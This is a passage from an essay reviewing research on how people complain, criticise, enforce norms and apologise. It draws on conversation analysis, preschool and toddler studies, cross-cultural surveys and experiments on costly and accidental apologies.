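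In about 85% of the replies, the person implicitly conceded having done something but defended it. When Joel complained that his mother used to hit him, she told him, "Whenever I hit you, it was because you lie." In about another 3%, the person conceded the act openly but still defended it, as Joel did when he answered that he lied because he was scared of her. About 5% of the replies were flat denials. Only one person, a policeman who had misquoted a scrap dealer, simply admitted what he had done and said sorry.

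Malle and colleagues cite a 2000 article by Dersley and his supervisor, Tony Wootton, as reporting that people contest 95% of direct complaints to some degree. This is compatible with a thesis in which most people concede, because the same reply can do both. Joel's mother concedes that she hit him but contests that she was at fault, so she belongs in both counts. A researcher who recorded only whether people accept or reject criticism would have to choose one for her, and would lose the most informative part of her reply.

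Concessions also let an argument move on to other questions. When a young woman called Clara told her sister Milly to get off her, Milly said she hadn't touched her. Clara said she had, Milly denied it again, and they got no further. Joel and his mother were at least as angry, but their argument moved from whether she hit him, to whether his lying justified it, to why he lied. Each of them admitted an act and disputed the reasons for it, much as one would expect from the Path Model.

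Some of these concessions may not be sincere. Dersley suggests that people answering a complaint may feel pressure both to avoid contradicting the other person outright and to avoid accepting fault. If so, "whenever I hit you" may partly reflect the ordinary habit of softening disagreement. Other analysts have claimed that denial is the expected reply to an accusation, because hesitation could look like guilt. Dersley answers that they would need to show that people admit fault as haltingly as they decline invitations, and his recordings contain hardly any admissions to check.

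Most strikingly, none of the complainers went on to clear the other person of blame, though they sometimes narrowed a complaint. In the experiments, by contrast, people readily lowered their blame after hearing a mitigating fact, and in the other set of recordings 27 of 34 accounts passed without reproach. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Nicki gave her reason before anyone had complained, so Trish had nothing to take back, whereas Dersley's complainers had already committed themselves, sometimes in front of a camera crew.

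Selection must be part of the explanation too. If someone complains, hears a good excuse and says "Oh, fair enough", there is no argument for Dersley to collect. He similarly warns that "dispute heavy" collections may make apologies look rarer than they are. His figures therefore describe what happens once a complaint has turned into an argument, and we can't use them to tell how often that happens.

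Malle and colleagues report a lower figure for married couples, citing Alberts (1989), who found denials and justifications in 65% of spouses' responses to each other's complaints. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because "contested to some degree" covers more than denials and justifications, but a lower figure makes sense if many of these complaints never became arguments. In interviews, couples told Alberts that they most wanted calm, constructive criticism from their partners, and least wanted yelling or personal attacks. Malle and colleagues also cite a finding that dissatisfied couples are more likely than satisfied ones to answer a complaint with another complaint.

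Dersley and Wootton (2001), in *In the heat of the sequence*, analysed three arguments that ended when one person walked out. The complaints leading up to the walkouts were about general defects in the other person, but each argument came to focus on what that person was doing at that moment. The person who walked out seemed to be responding to the other's persistence in something that had already drawn a complaint. This gives some support to Stivers and colleagues' view of persistence, from quarrels about much more than who should answer a question. But there are only three cases, and people must often persist in annoying each other without anyone leaving.

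### Complaining to someone else

Ruth could also have complained about Tom to a friend. She would have had to say more than "You read my message out in the meeting", because the friend wouldn't know what the message said, who was in the room or why it mattered. Complaints to the offender's face are shorter than complaints to someone else. *Complaints about transgressions and misconduct* (Drew, 1998) is one of the main studies of how people build the longer kind. Drawing on it, Malle and colleagues say that the speaker typically describes the circumstances and the specific act in detail, and sometimes finishes by reporting a feeling, as in "I was so angry."

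Complaining to a friend also has a different purpose. Ruth is unlikely to reform Tom this way, but she can vent and find out whether someone else agrees that he broke a norm. Listeners often take the complainer's side. Malle and colleagues add that this can be a first step towards shutting the offender out of a group, and that wanting an ally may tempt people to exaggerate the harm the offender did or how bad his motives were.

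Complaints made to a third party give researchers more detail than complaints made directly to the person at fault, but they are less reliable. When Ruth complains to someone else about Tom, she has to spell out the facts she thinks make him blameworthy, which she could leave unsaid with Tom himself. But Tom isn't there to say he thought everyone knew, so nobody corrects her if she claims he did it to humiliate her.

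Ruth's friend may also shape the complaint. Drew and Walker (2009), in *Going too far*, found that people often draw the listener in step by step before complaining openly, and the listener may be the first to put the complaint into words. Sometimes the listener then goes further than the person with the grievance will follow. Ruth might mention the meeting and sigh, her friend might call Tom a snake, and Ruth might answer that he isn't that bad. "Snake" would then be a poor measure of how much Ruth blamed Tom, because her friend chose the word out of loyalty to her.

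## Field studies of children, daily life and other societies

Dersley had trouble finding arguments to study, but researchers who study small children find material quickly. Observers who spent three hours in each of four Californian preschools reported 98 transgressions, about eight an hour.

### Tears and classroom rules

The psychologists Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel ran that study to find out whether people respond differently to different kinds of wrongdoing. Turiel holds that moral norms and conventions are separate kinds, and that children form a concept of each from different experiences, whereas Voiklis and Malle put the two on a continuum. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978) reports the finished study of ten preschools. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci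 and Turiel, 1976) gives more detailed early figures from the first four, where the children were three to five years old.

An event counted as moral if it ended in an injustice, such as an injury, a loss or a broken promise. It counted as conventional if it upset the social order, for example when a child made a mess or jumped rope indoors.

In the early figures, children responded to 82.5% of the moral transgressions, and the child who responded was nearly always the victim. Two-thirds of these responses were emotional, such as crying or an angry command. About a third mentioned the victim's injury or loss, and a third were physical, such as hitting the offender. Adults who stepped in mostly took up the victim's complaint. Just over half gave a reason like "You shouldn't hit because you hurt people", and some got the victim to describe his feelings to the offender.

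By contrast, children responded to only four of the fifty conventional transgressions, and in three of those the child was copying an adult. Adults gave a command or request in 71% of cases and stated a rule in 24%, but they seldom explained what the rule was for.

In the finished study, across all ten schools, children and adults responded to moral transgressions equally often, so children settle such matters among themselves less than the early figures suggested. Adults still made almost all the responses to conventional transgressions.

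Turiel argues that these experiences teach different lessons. A boy who hits another child sees him cry, and can work out that hitting is bad without hearing of any rule. A boy who jumps rope indoors sees nothing bad happen until the teacher objects, so he can learn only that there is a rule. Nucci and Turiel found that adults responded with equal intensity to both kinds of act, so a child can't tell them apart by how cross the adults are. One teacher told a boy who had been drawing on things with a crayon that it was "ridiculous".

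The definitions partly explain this result. The researchers counted an event as moral only when somebody suffered an injury or loss, so people would be expected to respond by talking about injury and loss. But the definitions didn't determine what children would think of the events. The researchers interviewed children who had seen a transgression and classed a child's view of it as moral if the child thought the act would be wrong even without a rule. The children's views matched the researchers' classification of the events in 83% of cases.

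Who responds is weaker evidence that people distinguish two kinds of norm. The victim of a punch has an obvious reason to object, whereas only the teacher minds about the skipping rope. Similarly, Ruth complained to Tom because it was her message. We would expect victims to complain more than bystanders even if people didn't divide norms into kinds.

How adults responded also depended on their training. In the early figures, teachers at a Montessori school did not respond to moral transgressions, and they handled most conventional ones with requests, while teachers elsewhere gave orders. The Montessori teachers presumably still disapproved of hitting.

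### What mothers say to toddlers

Children hear reasons long before preschool. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when a child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Mothers tried to stop or criticised the child about ten times an hour. Of the 1,861 incidents, 120 involved harm to a person or pet, 699 involved danger to the child, and 1,042 involved only inconvenience, such as spilled food. Dahl left breaches of convention out of the analysis because they made up only about 2% of what the mothers objected to.

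Mothers gave a reason in 41% of the incidents, regardless of the type of incident. When the child had hurt someone, 63% of the reasons they gave were about harm to others ("That'll hurt your sister"). When the child was in danger, the most common reason was that he would hurt himself. Because mothers give these reasons, it is hard to know how much children work out for themselves, as Turiel supposes they do. A two-year-old who knows that biting is bad because it hurts may have learned this from seeing his sister cry, but his mother has probably also told him.

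Mothers were also firmer about harm to others. When a child hurt someone, 90% of their commands were direct ("Don't hit your brother") rather than suggestions ("Let's not hit each other"), compared with 76% when he was in danger and 73% when he was being a nuisance. They also distracted him less and rarely gave way. If he got upset, they softened what they said in 8% of the incidents of harm to others, compared with 41% when he was in danger and 51% when he was being a nuisance.

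The amount of harm doesn't explain why mothers were stricter about biting than about climbing on a counter. On a five-point scale of how badly someone could have been hurt, coders rated the child's dangerous acts, such as climbing, 2.94 on average and his attacks on others 2.05. Dahl suggests that mothers care more about harm to others, that they can't prevent biting with something like a baby gate, and that biting doesn't hurt the child, so pain won't discourage him. If so, how firmly someone criticises depends partly on what she thinks the offender still needs to be taught. A researcher who used firmness to measure how bad an act was would rank these acts wrongly.

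Timing may also explain some of the difference, since a mother can easily distract a child who is heading for the stairs but has little reason to distract one who has already bitten his brother. Mothers stepped in after the act in 33% of the incidents of harm, but in only 7% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the inconvenient ones.

The classification is also partly circular. When observers couldn't tell why a mother had intervened, typically in 30 to 40% of incidents, they telephoned her to ask, and coders classified the incident by her answer. A mother who was thinking about harm would tend to mention it when she intervened and to give an answer that led coders to classify the incident under harm.

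### The puppet who played it wrong

These children mostly received criticism. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether small children will criticise someone who has done nothing to them. They taught 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds some invented games. In one, called "daxing", the player uses a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max arrived, said he was going to dax, and tilted the board.

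For comparison, each child also saw tasks in which the experimenter had shown two actions without calling either a mistake, and Max said only that he would show the child something. Max did the same thing with the objects in both kinds of task, so a child who simply disliked that action should have objected equally often in both.

The three-year-olds objected more when the action was a mistake, and they used the language of rules, such as "No! It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds rarely spoke like that. But when the researchers also counted plain orders such as "Take the stick!", children of both ages objected more to the mistake.

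In another experiment, 24 three-year-olds all learned a game, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested far more if he had said he was going to dax than if he had said he would rather build, so they seem to have thought that the rule applied to him only if he joined the game. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the location instead of the announcement. The same act was a mistake in one place and proper in another, and three-year-olds, though not two-year-olds, protested more where it was a mistake.

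This is surprising because children in the preschools almost never objected to a breach of convention. But before the games, the experimenters had each child watch Max make three simple mistakes, to get the child used to stepping in. Children who corrected him then also tended to protest later (r = 0.46), and Rakoczy and colleagues suspect that some of the silent ones noticed the mistakes but were shy. There was also no teacher present to correct Max for them. The experiments therefore show what three-year-olds are able to object to, but don't measure how often they do so in daily life.

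Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, doubt that the protests show a grasp of norms. An adult had told the children how daxing is done, so they may have been objecting to disobedience. They may have thought that Max couldn't manage the game and needed help. Or they may have objected because he said one thing and did another, as a child might if someone announced "I'm going to jump" and then sat down. This last explanation could also account for the second experiment, since only Max's announcement changed. Children also protest when someone does something plainly stupid. In a 2012 study by Kenward that Brandl and colleagues describe, three- to five-year-olds objected more to a puppet that polished jewels with a black marker than to one that sorted them by the wrong colour.

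*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a related objection, arguing that rules which define a game aren't social norms, so these experiments reveal little about how children learn norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has indeed stopped playing chess rather than wronged anybody, but his opponent will still complain and expect him to put the rook back.

Some of the best evidence against the sceptical explanations comes from a 2012 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, included in Brandl and colleagues' survey. Three-year-olds protested at moral violations by members of any group, but enforced the rules of a game only on their own group. If they were just trying to help an incompetent puppet, it is hard to see why they would help outsiders with morals but not with games. The result also fits Turiel's view that moral norms apply to everybody and conventions only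 to those who share them.

Most of this work used puppets and tested children from a few rich countries. Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies, some of them small-scale. Each child learned a rule for sorting objects and then watched another child sort them. Children generally stepped in more often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rule than when the other child was following it. How often they stepped in varied between societies, as did whether they relied more on words, on gestures or on moving the objects themselves. Children who were corrected were more likely to adopt the rule.

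These results are more convincing because the offender was a real child rather than a puppet. They also show that a researcher who studied only transcripts would miss silent corrections, such as when a child moves a block to the right pile.

### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

Turiel's main evidence for two kinds of norm comes from interviews with children. An experimenter describes a child who hits another, or who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether that was wrong. If the answer is yes, the experimenter asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls this finding a major achievement, because Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg,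 the leading earlier theorists of moral development, had thought that young children treat all rules alike.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that the harmful acts in these interviews nearly all came from the schoolyard, even when the interviewees were imprisoned psychopathic murderers. They presented more serious cases to 1,635 adults online. Each participant read one pair of stories and said whether the act in each was OK. Six of the nine sets of stories tested whether permission from an authority made a difference.

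| Harmful act | Said it was OK if allowed | Said it was OK if forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many participants also thought it was OK for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. The effect was much smaller for slavery, which 11% of participants thought was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. Kelly and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Turiel's theory, whether people judge a harmful act to be wrong sometimes depends on authority, place or time.

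The table is weaker evidence against Turiel than it looks. In its bottom three rows, at least 78% of people said the act was wrong even with permission. In the top row, permission may affect consent as well as the rule. A commando who knows that his training includes rough handling has arguably agreed to it, while one whose sergeant ignores a ban has not. The order of the stories also affected the answers in all but three scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret this.

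Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) made a reply along these lines in *The Morality of Harm*. They repeated the study in a modified form and asked participants to explain their answers. Their results largely supported a revised version of Turiel's claim, that people treat an act as wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say, if they think it is unjust or violates rights as well as causing harm. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Someone who thinks that whipping was wrong even in 1700 will naturally call it unjust, and we can't tell whether he judged it wrong because he thought it unjust or is merely using the word to express his verdict.

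Another defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Victor Kumar, is that a real psychological kind can have exceptions, because its features only have to occur together most of the time. The encyclopedia leaves the question open.

The theory also has trouble explaining why some people treat apparently harmless acts as moral offences. In a 1987 study, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. They considered this seriously wrong, regardless of local custom. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues answered that the Hindus did see a victim, since they believed the father's soul would not receive salvation.

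The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia directly whether anyone was hurt by acts such as eating the family dog after a car killed it. Many people, especially poorer ones, still condemned acts he had designed to be harmless. His questions differed from Turiel's, but Berniūnas and colleagues used much closer ones in 2016 and 2020 and found that people often gave "moral" answers about acts they themselves called harmless.

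Turiel's group had found the same problem among American students. Some said that incest would be wrong whatever the law or local practice, but justified this by custom or by what is natural, without mentioning harm, justice or rights. Turiel and his co-authors chose not to call these judgements moral, which protects the theory by changing what "moral" covers.

Permission can also be a reply to criticism, such as "The teacher said I could." It works completely for pyjamas, fairly well for spanking, and badly for pulling hair. This pattern roughly fits a continuum, but the same percentages could come from people who all draw a sharp line and put it in different places. Kelly and colleagues' study can't distinguish between the two because each participant saw only one pair of stories. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same people about many acts.

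A critic's words are an unreliable guide to the kind of norm she has in mind. "We don't do that here" sounds like an appeal to convention, but many parents also say it about biting, which is wrong because it hurts people.

### Confronting and gossiping

Anthropologists have studied how adults enforce norms in places without teachers or bosses. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Polly Wiessner (2005) analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a Kalahari people who had traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. She wanted to know what people in such a society lose by punishing others and how they limit those losses. The Ju/'hoansi criticised one another much more than they gave praise. They used jokes, mockery, complaints and harsh rebukes, but seldom violence. Critics often acted together, so no one had to face the offender's anger alone.

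Her conversations show what people said in a community where everyone knew one another and would continue to need one another. Joking criticism is hard to count, though. If a hunter's friends tease him about the size of his share, an outsider may hear only a joke, while the hunter understands that they are calling him greedy.

Diaries can record some of the cases in which people say nothing to the offender. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports from 257 people about norm violations they had come across and how they had responded. People were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim, had more power than the offender or valued him more. They were more likely to gossip if they had less power, valued him less or felt disgusted, or if the violation was severe.

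The result about severity matters most for interpreting transcripts. If people take serious offences to a third party, face-to-face complaints will overrepresent minor ones, and the tone of those complaints will be weak evidence of how bad people think wrongdoing can be. This may be one reason the recorded reproaches between adults were mostly about minor offences.

In the preschools too, the child who objected to a moral transgression was nearly always the victim. People are also more willing to correct an offender they value, which is less obvious, because one might expect them to spare their friends. Molho and colleagues explain this by the benefit of changing the offender's behaviour, weighed against the risk of retaliation. There is more to gain from correcting a flatmate, whom you will see tomorrow, than a stranger on a train, whom you will probably never see again.

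Participants reported their own behaviour, so the figures reflect what they remembered and were willing to admit. People may forget mild irritations that they let pass, and some may report confronting an offender who noticed only a sigh. Nobody assigned participants to be powerful or victimised, so powerful people may differ from others in more than their power, although the experiments on power in *Seething but Quiet* agree with the diaries.

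### What people in 57 countries approve of

In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 participants to rate how appropriate it was to respond in various ways to someone who broke a norm of cooperation or behaved oddly in public. Because participants rated these responses rather than reporting what they had done, their answers are about the norms of criticism, which the experiments on harsh and hypocritical critics also tested.

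In every society studied, the less appropriate people found an act, the more appropriate they found it to confront, avoid or gossip about the offender. These societies thus all seem to share a rough sense of proportion, at least as an ideal.

People in different countries disagreed about which sanctions were appropriate. A country that was relatively tolerant of a sanction for one offence tended to be tolerant of it for others, so there seem to be national norms about sanctions as well as offences. But countries did not fall on a general scale from strict to lenient. Where people thought it less appropriate to confront an offender physically or shut him out, they thought gossip more appropriate.

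Open confrontation is a poor measure of strictness in some of these countries. People who would never make a scene at a bus stop might care just as much about queue-jumping and talk about it at dinner. Similarly, correcting others was common among children across the societies Kanngiesser and colleagues studied, but how the children did it varied.

The convenience samples included many students, so they don't represent whole countries, and students in different countries may resemble one another more than older people do. Approval is also a poor guide to conduct, since someone may sincerely think it right to confront a queue-jumper and still say nothing.

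A later survey by Eriksson and colleagues (2025), *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, covered 25,422 people in 90 societies. It asked about 150 everyday norms, each for a particular behaviour in a particular situation, and not about how to respond to offenders. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty were generally more permissive, but less permissive about behaviour that could bother other people in a particular situation. Compared with data from about twenty years earlier, norms had relaxed overall but had become stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Criticisms made in the 2000s may therefore no longer reflect what people object to.

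### How often people talk about right and wrong

Moral content appears to be rare in everyday conversation, which suggests that people don't spend much of the day criticising one another. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 people what share of their interactions touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. They then had people code 50,961 sound samples recorded unobtrusively from the daily lives of 542 participants. Only 4.7% of the samples with conversation contained moral content. Their computer analysis of 111,886 Facebook posts by 3,822 people found moral content in 2.2%.

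Part of the gap between 21.5% and 4.7% may arise because participants estimated the share of whole interactions that touched on morality, while the coders judged short samples. If two friends talk for an hour and spend three minutes on a colleague's dishonesty, the interaction touches on morality but most samples of it do not.

The low figure also doesn't measure how often people criticize each other, because some moral talk is praise or debate, and a good deal of criticism contains nothing that sounds moral. A coder who heard "You read my message out in the meeting" in a short clip could easily miss the criticism without knowing that the message was private. The toddlers' mothers intervened about ten times an hour, but many of these interventions were as simple as "Put the phone down", and it is doubtful that most of them would count as moral content either.

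Even so, the recordings are the best evidence here of how common explicit moral talk is, because they don't depend on memory. People overestimate how common it is, perhaps because quarrels are easier to remember than routine conversations. Researchers who gather only memorable disputes will make the same mistake, but collecting many explicit moral disputes from ordinary days will take thousands of hours of recordings.

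## What apologies show

When Ruth complained, Tom first gave an excuse and then apologised. He could also have denied reading out the message, or justified doing so. The four replies differ in how much of her complaint Tom would be conceding.

| Reply | What Tom might say | Did it happen? | Was it wrong? | Was he responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I never read it out." | No | Left open | Left open |
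| Justification | "The client was about to sign on the wrong figures." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Excuse | "I thought everyone knew." | Yes | Yes | Not fully |
| Apology | "I shouldn't have read it out. I'm sorry." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apologising helps, which is odd because the apologiser concedes everything. Tom disputes none of the facts that blame depends on in the Path Model, so if Ruth blames him less after he apologises, the model has to explain why.

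Researchers also learn less about which facts matter from a bare apology than from an excuse. Someone who says "I thought everyone knew" treats their belief as relevant, but a person who only apologizes doesn't identify any relevant fact. Theorists disagree about whether an apology is an account. Kirchhoff notes in *Apologies; Words of Magic* that some typologies of accounts include apologies, that Scott and Lyman's does not, and that the sociologist Erving Goffman explicitly distinguished apologies from accounts.

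### Goffman's divided offender

In *Relations in Public* (1971), Goffman describes an apologiser as splitting himself into a part that is guilty of the offence and a part that dissociates itself from the offence and affirms the rule. In a full apology, the offender shows embarrassment, makes clear that he knows how he should have behaved, accepts that others may disapprove, condemns his own conduct and offers to make amends. When Tom says "I should have asked," he is criticising himself as Ruth did.

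This may explain why apologising helps. Ruth may resent the incident partly because it suggests that Tom sees nothing wrong with passing on private messages. An apology can't undo what he did, but it can show that he doesn't think this, or no longer does. If resentment is largely a response to the offender's attitude, as Strawson argued, the apology should weaken Ruth's resentment.

Goffman also noticed that an offender can exaggerate his self-criticism so that other people feel obliged to tell him he is being too hard on himself. If Tom called himself the worst colleague in the company, Ruth would probably have to say that what he did wasn't that bad. Her answer would be some evidence of how serious she thought the offence was, though politeness would make it more lenient than her real opinion.

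### Greater harm, fuller apologies

In 1981 the psychologists Barry Schlenker and Bruce Darby asked students to imagine bumping into someone in a public place. They varied how much harm the bump did and how responsible the student was. After a trivial bump, students favoured a perfunctory apology such as "pardon me". As harm and responsibility increased, students were more likely to express remorse and offer help. Stivers and colleagues found no apologies when people reproached one another for things like declining a drink, perhaps because the offences were minor.

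In *Children's reactions to apologies*, Darby and Schlenker (1982) told 221 schoolchildren about offenders who differed in how responsible they were, how much harm they did and how fully they apologised. The children blamed and punished an offender less after a fuller apology, forgave him more readily, and thought he felt more remorse. Apologies affected the seventh-graders more than the younger children, who seem to have been less able to combine an apology with the other facts.

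"Blame" may mean two things here. A child who blames an apologetic offender less may have decided that the offender was less at fault, or may still think he was fully at fault but no longer hold it against him. The Path Model describes how people judge fault, so only the first would be a problem for the model.

### Which parts matter

In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) asked which parts of an apology matter most. Participants imagined hiring an accountant who had filed an incorrect tax return in his last job. His apology contained some or all of six components: expressing regret, explaining what went wrong, acknowledging responsibility, promising not to do it again, offering to repair the damage, and asking for forgiveness. In the first experiment, 333 adults learned only which components the apology contained. In the second, 422 students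 read the apology itself.

Apologies with more components seemed more effective. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, offering repair came next, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* also puts explanation among the top three. Acknowledging responsibility is what distinguishes an apology from an excuse, so an offender who gives only an explanation may seem to be making excuses.

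Half the participants read that the accountant hadn't known the tax rules, and half that he had knowingly filed a false return. According to *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), a news report on the research, the components had the same relative value in both cases, but participants were less willing to accept an apology for dishonesty. This makes sense, since an employer has less reason to trust a promise to stop lying when it comes from an applicant who has lied. But the participants only judged written statements, and the accountant hadn't harmed any of them.

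Some of these components may also depend on language. In 1984 the linguists Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain described a project comparing apologies and requests across several languages, including Hebrew, Danish, German and Russian. Participants filled in the missing line in short written dialogues. In one, a student who had promised to return her professor's book that day realises she has left it at home. The researchers sorted the answers into five strategies: a formula such as "I'm sorry", taking responsibility, an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise that it won't happen again.

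Blum-Kulka and Olshtain separated the act of apologising from its wording. An apology makes sense only if the speaker's action or inaction affected the hearer and at least one of them sees it as a breach of a norm. The speaker can then use a formula, another strategy, or both. Formulas vary by language. A common Hebrew one, *slicha*, literally means "forgiveness", so a Hebrew speaker can ask for forgiveness as casually as an English speaker says "sorry". Lewicki and colleagues' finding that asking for forgiveness has low value may therefore not carry over to other languages.

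Their scheme is looser than the definition psychologists tend to use. A student who says only that her bus was late has used one of the five strategies without admitting fault. Bennett and Dewberry (1994) give nearly the same remark, about a car breaking down, as an example of an excuse. A researcher comparing how often people apologise in two countries would get different answers depending on the scheme.

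### Paying to be believed

Anyone can apologize without giving anything up, including someone who did harm on purpose and plans to do it again. *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) presents a simple model of when a victim should believe an apology.

Suppose that Jim has eaten Bob's ice cream and gained *e* from it. If he took it by accident, he wants to keep getting along with Bob, which is worth *c* to him each time they cooperate. If he is exploiting Bob, he cares only about what he can take. Bob doesn't know which is true, and will end the relationship if exploitation seems too likely. If *w* is the probability that they will deal with each other again after any given occasion, they can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) further occasions. An apology that costs Jim *a* shows that he is not exploiting Bob when

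*e* < *a* < *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

An apology is convincing only if its cost, *a*, is greater than *e*, the amount an exploitative Jim would gain from another theft. A cooperative Jim will apologize as long as *a* is less than the future relationship is worth to him. As an invented example, let *e* be 5, *c* be 2 and *w* be 0.9. Jim and Bob can then expect nine more occasions, worth 18 to a cooperative Jim, so any apology costing between 5 and 18 is convincing. If *w* is only 0.5, they can expect one more occasion, worth 2, so an apology that would deter an exploitative Jim would cost a cooperative Jim more than the relationship is worth.

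The researchers then tested whether costly apologies seem more sincere. In the first experiment, 60 Japanese undergraduates imagined that a friend had forgotten to return their electronic dictionary. They found his apology more sincere if he also bought them lunch, by 0.88 standard deviations. But a free lunch may simply put people in a good mood, so the second experiment, with 77 students, used costly apologies that gave the victim no material benefit. In one story, the friend changed his flight to apologise sooner. The effect was slightly larger, at 1.04 standard deviations.

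In the third experiment, 42 students each believed that another student had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them the other 200. They then received a handwritten note that read "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the sender had paid 500 yen to write his own message, and half that he had copied a ready-made one for free. The paid apology seemed 1.11 standard deviations more sincere. Only one of the 21 students who received it chose to send a complaint, compared with seven of the 21 who received the free one. The student who complained after the paid apology wrote that the sender wouldn't really pay the fee.

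Hardship makes an apology seem more sincere only if the offender chose it. In a follow-up, participants rated an apology 4.67 out of 5 for sincerity when the offender had waited an hour outside their workplace to make it, but 3.41 when a train accident had stranded him for an hour. An ordinary apology that involved no hardship scored 3.83, which suggests that people weren't just pleased that the offender had suffered too.

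Strictly speaking, the note in the third experiment was an excuse with "sorry" attached. It may also have seemed true, because participants knew that a computer had limited the sender to two possible divisions of the money. The Path Model is about whether the offender acted by accident, so it can partly explain why apologising helps, since a costly apology can be evidence that the offender didn't act on purpose. It doesn't explain why apologising would help someone who admits acting on purpose.

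The samples were small, and students in the third experiment had no future relationship with the sender, although in the model a future relationship is what makes an apology worth the trouble. Ohtsubo and Watanabe reply that people evolved to be sensitive to how much trouble an apology takes in communities where nearly everyone met again. But people could also learn from experience that those who go to some trouble usually care, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

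The finding that costly apologies seem more sincere than free ones appears fairly robust. Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues found it in all seven countries they studied, including Chile, Indonesia and the United States (*Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*). Earlier work had also suggested that after an accident, a costly apology seems more sincere than a free one but wins no more forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi failed to replicate this pattern (*Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*).

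### Apologising for an accident

Apologies may not be a direct guide to blame, because people may think that someone who isn't at fault should sometimes apologise. The best-known reason to think so comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck". In his example, a lorry driver who is not at fault kills a child who runs into the road. A bystander will regret what happened, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one who did it. He may want to make amends. Friends will tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily.

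According to Sussman (2014), Williams used the case to criticise a picture of morality built around obligation and blame, in which agent-regret can only be a confusion. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* instead argues that agent-regret is a kind of guilt, and that people can feel guilty without believing they did wrong. On either view, the driver can tell the parents "I'm so sorry" without admitting fault, and still mean more than a neighbour who says the same words.

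In 2019 Rachana Kamtekar and Shaun Nichols set out two puzzles about accidental harm. One is why people feel guilty about harm they know wasn't their fault. The other is why observers are wary of people who feel no guilt about such harm, even when they don't blame them for it. *"False positive" emotions, responsibility, and moral character* (Anderson, 2021) reports six studies relevant to the second puzzle. Participants thought that someone who felt guilty about accidentally spilling coffee on another person was a better person, less to blame, and less likely to commit moral offences than someone who felt no guilt. In a game, they were also more willing to trust people who felt guilty.

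Observers did not think better of the character of people who felt extreme guilt about an accident they had no causal connection to. Causal involvement therefore seems to affect when observers think guilt is appropriate, even when the person isn't at fault. But guilt may matter to them mainly as a clue to character. Anderson found some support for this, since people who said they would feel guilty about accidents scored lower on a psychopathy scale.

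If a story says only that a collision was an accident, observers might also suspect that the driver was careless. Nobes varied a driver's negligence and the severity of the outcome in two experiments, with 343 and 341 participants, and found that negligence strongly influenced moral judgements.

Self-driving cars make it harder to suspect the people inside of careless driving. In *Guilt without fault*, participants generally agreed that people aren't responsible for what they can't control, and said that the occupants of a self-driving car shouldn't feel guilty about an accident. But they still attributed feelings of guilt to the occupants. These answers may be consistent, since one can expect people to have a feeling without thinking they should. More strangely, participants held these passengers more legally liable than the driver of an ordinary car. Causal involvement can't explain this,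 since a passenger contributes less to a collision than a driver does. Perhaps participants just wanted someone to pay compensation.

On balance, people seem to distinguish causing a harm from being at fault for it, as Cushman's work on blame suggests. But most of this evidence is about guilt rather than apology. A better test would vary both whether a person caused the harm and whether he was careless, then ask separately whether he is to blame and whether he should apologise. If people expect a blameless driver to apologise but not a blameless passenger, they care about causation for its own sake.

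Saying "sorry" doesn't by itself show that a person admits doing wrong, since people also say it about things they didn't cause, such as the weather. Strangers are more willing to lend their phone to someone who first says sorry about the rain.

### Apologies nobody means

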